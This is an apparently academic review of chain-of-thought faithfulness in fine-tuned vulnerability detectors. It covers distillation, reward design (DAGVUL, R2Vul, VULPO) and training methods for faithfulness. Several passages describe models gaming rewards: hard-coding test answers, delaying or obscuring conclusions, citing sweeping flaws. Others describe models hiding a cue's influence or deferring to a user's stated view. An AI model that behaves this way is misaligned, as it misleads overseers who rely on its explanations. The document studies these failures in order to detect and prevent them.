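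Small students may be unable to use a teacher's reasoning, while large ones can use it but often don't need to. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct mathematical solution and had them finish it. A model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Some of the difference must come from problems the larger model could have solved without help.

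### How much the content of a trace matters

If student models learn only what reasoning looks like, the content of their training traces should matter little. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems by fine-tuning small models on human-written solutions, model-written traces with right answers, and model-written traces with wrong answers.

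The models often improved more from training on traces with wrong answers than on correct human solutions. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy was 23% with model-written traces and 17% with human solutions. The researchers think the models learned more easily from text that resembled their own writing. Results also improved when a model paraphrased the human solutions, which supports this explanation. The researchers report the highest test score reached during training, so the gains may be inflated.

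The traces' content mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The three models solved almost no puzzles before training. They solved 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer traces and 34% to 38% after training on right-answer traces. *VulnLLM-R* likewise argues that student models need correct traces for vulnerability detection because these models lack the necessary security knowledge.

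The Countdown result is also evidence against the idea that fine-tuned models only copy reasoning without using it. The models trained only on wrong answers could not have improved by copying those answers, so they must have learned something from the steps. A similar experiment would work badly for detectors because there are only two verdicts, and a student trained only on wrong ones could learn to give the opposite of the correct verdict.

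### When the trace disappears

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found that a model can lose its reasoning trace and still improve at a task. They took four models that normally reason before answering and fine-tuned them on chemistry questions whose answers contained short explanations but no separate reasoning traces.

The share of chemistry answers with a complete trace fell to 0% for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. After training on traces from GPT-5-mini instead, Qwen3-8B reached 55% accuracy and kept most of its traces, so it could reach similar accuracy with or without them.

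The models may still have reasoned in writing, but in the answer instead of the trace, because each training answer gave an explanation before the final choice. The experiment also removed traces from the training data, whereas a student that copies its teacher's traces is trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that task scores can improve without a trace, but not that models make no use of the traces they do write.

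On school mathematics, by contrast, the traces seem to have helped. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for 60% of the mathematics problems and solved 98% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it solved only about 53% of the rest. The problems without traces may have been harder, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

A fine-tuned model may also fail to write complete traces. After training on GPT-5-mini's traces, Olmo-3-7B wrote a complete trace for only 24% of the chemistry questions. Twist and colleagues recommend reporting both a fine-tuned model's accuracy and how often it produces a usable trace. Researchers need this rate for a vulnerability detector before they can test whether its traces affect its verdicts.

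### Which explanation fits detectors better?

On familiar weakness types, fine-tuned models probably copy their teachers' reasoning without using it. VulnLLM-R's label-only version did better on these types, so a model can reach those verdicts without a reasoning trace. LLMVulExp's student wrote clear explanations that were often wrong. In *SCOTT*, students trained on human explanations wrote reasons before their answers, but the reasons had little effect on the answers.

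The traces probably matter more on unfamiliar code. VulnLLM-R's advantage on unseen weakness types and on Java is hard to explain if the student learned only to imitate the teachers' style. But the advantage could still come from training on the traces. Learning to predict a sentence about a missing length check may teach the model to represent length checks internally, and it could then use that knowledge without relying on its own trace.

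### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could fine-tune three students from the same base model, using the same functions and labels:

- The true-trace student learns from traces that the teacher wrote for each function.
- The shuffled-trace student learns from traces written for other functions with the same label and weakness type. Variable names would have to match the new function, so that the student doesn't just learn to write names that aren't in the code.
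- The label-only student learns the verdicts without any traces.

The shuffled traces still predict the verdict and sound like the teacher, but they don't describe the code they accompany. If the first two students are equally accurate, then training on traces about the right function did not improve accuracy.

Each student would then take the cited-flaw test and the twin swap on new patched pairs. The label-only student writes no explanations, so researchers would test it with the code edits and traces from the true-trace student. They should also measure how well the two trace-trained students do when they must answer immediately. The table shows what different hypotheses predict for the true-trace student.

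| How the true-trace student decides | Accuracy compared with shuffled traces | Effect of removing the cited flaw | Effect of swapping the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| It derives the reason from the code and uses it | higher | large | large |
| It learned from the traces but decides without them | higher | large if it cites the real flaw | near zero |
| It picks a reason from surface features and follows it | about equal | near zero | large |
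| It decides from surface features and ignores the trace | about equal | near zero | near zero |

The shuffled-trace student is a useful comparison for the third row. It has learned that a trace predicts the verdict, but not that the trace should match the code. Swapping the trace may therefore change its verdicts even though fixing the cited flaw has little effect. If the true-trace student shows the same pattern, it has learned from training to follow a trace without checking it against the code.

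Fine-tuning results vary from run to run, so the researchers would need to train each student several times. They should also report results for familiar and unseen weakness types separately, because an average over both could hide that a student's verdicts depend on its traces for unseen types but not for familiar ones.

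## Can training make the verdict depend on the explanation?

Training can probably make the verdict depend on the explanation, since researchers have trained models to rely more on their reasoning traces when solving puzzles. The training methods designed for vulnerability detectors instead reward explanations for being correct or well organised, and none of the papers introducing them appears to test whether the verdict depends on the explanation.

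### Rewarding only the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied what happens to traces when reinforcement learning rewards only right answers. Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically marked puzzles. They measured two properties of the traces before and after training.

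The first is causal importance. The researchers cut the trace off after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability $p_k$ of its eventual answer with the probability $p_T$ after the full trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A detector that gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.95 wherever its trace is cut scores zero, so by this test the trace has no effect on the verdict. A high score doesn't show which claim in the trace affected the verdict, or whether any did, because cutting a trace removes computation as well as content.

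The second property is sufficiency. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the trace with the answer deleted and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. For example, given the false `memcpy` explanation for the patched version of `store`, GPT-4o-mini would presumably predict "vulnerable" without the code. With the code, the length check might lead it to predict "safe", and the trace would score 0. But two random guesses between two verdicts agree half the time, so this is a lenient test for detectors.

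Training on right answers alone lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without a trace. This version was 5.3 points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on the other tasks. This supports their explanation that the model could learn some tasks without its trace, so the reward did not favor useful traces on those tasks.

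Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A detector that starts at 50% on equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions can gain at most 50. The threshold may not apply to vulnerability detection, because the researchers preferred tasks with more than two possible answers. Still, a detector can easily earn this kind of reward without using its trace.

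One of the two remedies Yu and colleagues found was a little supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with low scores, they collected traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained on the reasoning but not the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without any, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved with enough examples.

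The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Here SR is the sufficiency score, and the best weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1. Accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, which is more convincing than a gain on the rewarded measure, since a model can learn to score well on whatever measure it is trained on.

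### How DAGVUL structures an explanation

Lu and colleagues also use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in DAGVUL, their method for training detectors. The detector writes its explanation as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps in which each step points back to the ones it relies on and no chain of steps forms a loop. For the `store` function, a correct graph could look like this:

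1. Source: `buf` has 64 bytes.
2. Source: the function rejects any `len` above 64.
3. Source: the function writes a zero to `buf[len]`.
4. Inference from Step 2: `len` can be 64.
5. Inference from Steps 1, 3 and 4: the zero can land one byte past the end.
6. Verified sink, from Step 5: the code has an out-of-bounds write.

Source steps may contain only facts stated in the code. Each inference must cite its premises by number and name the kind of analysis that connects them, such as following data through the program. The graph ends in one or more sinks. A verified sink is a reported flaw, and a sanitised sink is an argument that a possible flaw can't occur.

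A step $v$ may come next only if all of its premises, written $\text{pa}(v)$, are already there:

$$\text{pa}(v) \subseteq \{v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\}$$

Step 5 therefore can't come before Step 4. Any verified sink makes the verdict "vulnerable", and a graph with only sanitised sinks makes it "safe", so an explanation can't end by reporting a flaw next to a "safe" verdict.

It doesn't make the sink depend on the earlier steps, because the detector still has the code as input. A detector could choose a verified sink because the code contains a `memcpy`, then cite whichever inference came last.

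### DAGVUL's training data and reward

Lu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the reference diagnosis when it wrote the training traces. To keep it from copying the diagnosis, they rejected any trace that used the diagnosis's explicit terms or whose similarity to the diagnosis exceeded 0.8. They dropped a function after three failed resampling attempts. This filter removes copied wording, but the diagnosis can still influence which facts DeepSeek-R1 selects.

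DeepSeek-R1 then turned each trace into a graph. Fixed rules deleted steps that did not lead to a sink and discarded graphs in which an inference supporting a flaw had no premises, leaving 8,157 graphs. Because the rules delete dead ends, the student learns from finished arguments and not from the search that produced them.

After supervised fine-tuning on these graphs, the detector trains with GRPO, writing 16 answers for each of 2,178 samples. The reward is

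$$R = \omega_1\,\delta_{\text{close}} + \omega_2\,\delta_{\text{final}}$$

The first term, $\delta_{\text{close}}$, indicates whether every path from a source step reaches a sink. The second, $\delta_{\text{final}}$, indicates whether DeepSeek-R1 judges that the sink matches the reference diagnosis. The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ set how much each term counts. A detector could earn the full reward even if it would have written the same sink whatever steps came before it.

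Training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's graphs with no dead-end paths from 32.90% to 73.25%, so more than a quarter still had at least one.

### What the baselines show

The next table compares versions of Qwen3-8B on the 114 SVEN samples mentioned earlier, half of them vulnerable and half patched. The counts follow from the published precision and recall, and the last column gives the F1 score, which combines the two.

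| Version of Qwen3-8B | Right cause named, of 57 flaws | False alarms on patched code | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, asked for a trace | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Untuned, with similar known flaws in the prompt | 39 | 31 | 61.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on traces | 49 | 46 | 64.5% |
| Preference training (ORPO) on traces | 47 | 47 | 62.3% |
| GRPO on ordinary traces | 36 | 31 | 58.1% |
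| Supervised fine-tuning on graphs | 32 | 12 | 63.4% |
| Full DAGVUL | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

Preference training leaves the same gap between detection and reasoning as supervised fine-tuning on traces. Detectors trained either way usually name the real flaw, but they flag the code about as often after the flaw is fixed as before.

DAGVUL's advantage comes from raising far fewer false alarms. It explains fewer real flaws than the untuned model does, and Lu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. They also say their models don't drift towards calling everything safe. This version doesn't call everything safe, but it was right on 95% of the patched functions and only 58% of the vulnerable ones.

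These counts allow the same rough estimate as before of how often removing the cited flaw changes the verdict. DAGVUL named the right cause in 33 functions and raised three false alarms on patched code, with one answer unscored. If the samples are matched pairs, it stopped reporting a flaw in at least 29 of the 33 pairs (88%) once the patch had removed the one it cited. The figure for supervised fine-tuning on traces was at most 22%. This is good indirect evidence that training can make a detector's verdict depend on the flaw it names. The true share may be lower, because some alarms on patched code were not counted as false if the judge accepted the reason. There was also no control edit.

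Lu and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn and retrained the model, but they did not alter a written step to see whether the sink changed, so the comparison does not show whether the written steps affect the answer. Without the reward for closed paths, Qwen3-8B named 33 causes and raised 12 false alarms, almost the same as before GRPO. This reward therefore seems to have prevented most of the remaining false alarms, although the evidence rests on nine functions.

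The results for the other ablation, which removes the judge's reward, are less reliable. The researchers exclude answers with no valid sink explanation, so, judging from the scores, only 73 of the 114 answers counted. DAGVUL's higher F1 of 77.5%, from a prompt that names the weakness type, similarly seems to be based on 76 answers.

### R2Vul and VULPO

The ORPO loss in *R2Vul* combines ordinary supervised training on the teacher's sound explanation $y^+$ with a penalty for finding the flawed one, $y^-$, too likely:

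$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The odds of an answer are $P/(1-P)$, $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Across five programming languages, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 3.8 to 6.7 F1 points higher when trained with this loss than with supervised fine-tuning alone. Two security experts compared explanations for 100 functions and preferred R2Vul's to those of two other methods in at least 92% of cases.

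Neither result measures faithfulness, because F1 scores the verdicts and the experts judged how good the explanations looked. Nobody altered an explanation to see whether the verdict changed. Pairs with the same verdict would teach a model more about reasons than R2Vul's pairs, which have opposite verdicts. For `store`, both explanations could conclude "vulnerable", with one citing `buf[len]` and the other citing the `memcpy`.

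*VULPO* scores the content of the explanation directly. A judge model with access to the vulnerability's description and patch gives each answer a reward of

$$R = 0.4\,r_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{1}(r_{\text{out}} > 0)\,(0.2\,r_{\text{loc}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{reason}}) + r_{\text{format}}$$

The outcome score $r_{\text{out}}$ is +1 if the outcome is right and −1 if it is wrong. The scores for finding the right lines, $r_{\text{loc}}$, and for explaining the cause, $r_{\text{reason}}$, are 0, 0.5 or 1, and they count only if the outcome is right. The total reward is 1 for a fully correct answer, 0.4 for a right outcome with a worthless explanation, and −0.4 for a wrong outcome. A badly formatted answer loses 0.2. Training also gives more weight to vulnerable functions and to those the model usually gets wrong, because otherwise the model can collect rewards by calling everything safe.

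With this method, Qwen3-4B was right about both versions of a pair in 22.6% of attempts, up from 7.5% before training and 15.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. When the researchers retrained the same model with R2Vul's method, it was right in only 5.4%. They attribute the low score to teacher models that had been shown the answer. R2Vul's own evaluation was easier because its safe examples were mostly unrelated functions.

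*VULPO* credits its reward with improving the "faithfulness" of the reasoning, but the judge compares explanations with the known flaw, so it measures correctness. The paper does not appear to report any test of whether the verdict depends on the reasoning. Its results on pairs of flawed and fixed code hint at whether the verdict depends on the flaw itself. When the untrained model named the right flaw, it also recognised the fix 86% of the time, compared with 81% after VULPO training. The trained model found many more flaws, but its verdicts did not follow the fixes any more closely.

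Rewards like these can make the verdict depend more on the trace as a side effect, because more accurate traces are more useful for reaching a correct verdict. They don't require that dependence, for the same reason that rewarding consistency doesn't.

### Training the explanation to admit what mattered

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) do train for faithfulness. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer, and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning trace written with the cue and predicts what the model answers without it. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence correctly, and training makes the new trace more likely and the old one less likely.

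The main measure is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly concludes that a cue didn't. For the general model gpt-oss-120b, this measure rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the simulator detected 12% of the cue's effects before training and 87% after. In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong and said they thought it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that it would normally say it was wrong but would adjust its answer to the user's view.

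This training changes what the model discloses but has little effect on its decisions. A model can keep deferring to professors as long as its explanations disclose this. For detectors, the cue might be a comment claiming that someone has already reviewed the function, or a name such as `safe_copy`.

The gains were narrower than the headline figures suggest. When another model wrote more varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. Training on cues also didn't carry over to these varied changes. Qwen3-235B still had trouble with cues that argued against an answer, and its score rose only from 53% to 57%. A comment such as "this is not a vulnerability" might cause similar trouble.

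### Training the answer to use the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to change the decision instead. They want information to pass from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer. One of their measures calculates $g_t$, how strongly a small change to token $t$ would affect the model's loss on its answer, and then takes the share that belongs to the trace $C$:

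$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

To check their measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, and a distilled DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Grad-Nec also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but a measure based on hiding the trace ranked the DeepSeek model higher. Agreement on two models is weak evidence for a measure, because a random ranking would be correct half the time.

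Their training leaves GRPO's rewards unchanged but alters how the model learns from them. One version blocks the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during each update. Another lets the model read the prompt normally but doesn't strengthen the direct connection between prompt and answer. A third updates the model only through the trace tokens, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the prompt a less dependable source.

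Jia and colleagues tested these methods on arithmetic with hints, code repair where the model could cheat by hard-coding the test answers, and general mathematics. They report that the models relied more on the trace, by these measures, and revealed shortcuts more openly in it. Models became less likely to follow wrong hints in some settings but not others.

Applied to a detector, the first version would hide the code from the verdict token during updates. The verdict could still draw on the code while ignoring the trace's wording, because each trace token attends to the code and its internal representation can carry information that the wording doesn't express. Using a separate model that receives only the text of the trace and returns the verdict would prevent this. It might reduce accuracy, as with the dementia models, and the first model could still write its trace to suit a verdict it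 had already reached.

### What an objective for detectors would need

The most direct approach would be to build the cited-flaw test into training, so that the detector gets a higher reward if removing the cited flaw changes its verdict more often than a control edit does.

A reward for faithfulness can conflict with a reward for correct verdicts. Suppose the detector blames the `memcpy` in `store`, but the function has a flaw elsewhere. If an edit bounds the copy, the faithfulness reward favours "safe" while the reward for correct verdicts still favours "vulnerable". The two rewards agree only when the explanation names the real flaw and the function has no other. Researchers could apply the faithfulness reward only in those cases, but this would exclude wrong explanations, where users most need to know what the verdict is based on.

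Counterfactual simulation avoids the conflict because it adjusts the explanation and not the verdict. Given the `memcpy` explanation and the edited code, the simulator would predict "safe". If the detector still answered "vulnerable", the explanation would have failed, and training would favour one that predicts the result. For a detector that reacts to surface features, that explanation could be that it flags any copy into a fixed-size buffer, whether or not the code checks the length. An analyst could then discount the alarm, but a developer would learn nothing about how to fix the code, so the training would also need a reward, such as VULPO's, for naming the real flaw.

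Either approach needs thousands of edited functions that compile, with a record of which flaws remain in each. Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, which CFVul already uses to train verdicts to change when a flaw is fixed, could supply the cases where the detector cites the real flaw. Edits for wrong explanations would have to be made during training, because the cited flaw changes as the detector learns. Training would also require more runs of the detector. VULPO samples eight answers per function, and testing each one with an edit to the cited flaw and a control edit would raise that to at least 24.

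### How a detector could game it

A detector that answers "vulnerable" to everything is perfectly predictable, so a simulator would score it highly regardless of its explanations. Hase and Potts use a second simulator that is given the answer but not the trace, so the reward can count only how much the trace improves prediction. Many of the edits should also change the verdict, which could be hard to arrange at first because many fine-tuned detectors flag both versions of a pair.

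Causal importance has a weakness specific to two-way verdicts. If a detector initially assigns probability 0.5 to each verdict and ends certain of one, no cut can contribute more than about 0.31 out of a maximum of 1. If it strongly favours the opposite verdict until the last sentence, the score approaches 1. Rewarding high scores could therefore train a detector to delay its conclusion, or to favour the wrong verdict until the end, without improving its reasoning.

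The cited-flaw reward encourages vague or sweeping explanations. If a detector cites "unsafe memory handling throughout the function", the edit to that flaw has to be so large that almost any verdict would change. To earn the reward, an explanation would have to name one line and one condition, and the control edit would have to be as large as the edit to the cited flaw.

A second judge is only a partial safeguard. When *VULPO* replaced the judge used in training with an independent one, the pair score fell only from 22.6% to 22.3%. That makes it unlikely that the detector had merely learned one judge's preferences, but neither judge could determine whether the model had used its trace to reach the verdict. A better check would keep one kind of intervention out of training. For example, researchers could train a detector with edits to the code, then swap its traces between patched pairs and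 test whether its verdicts change accordingly.
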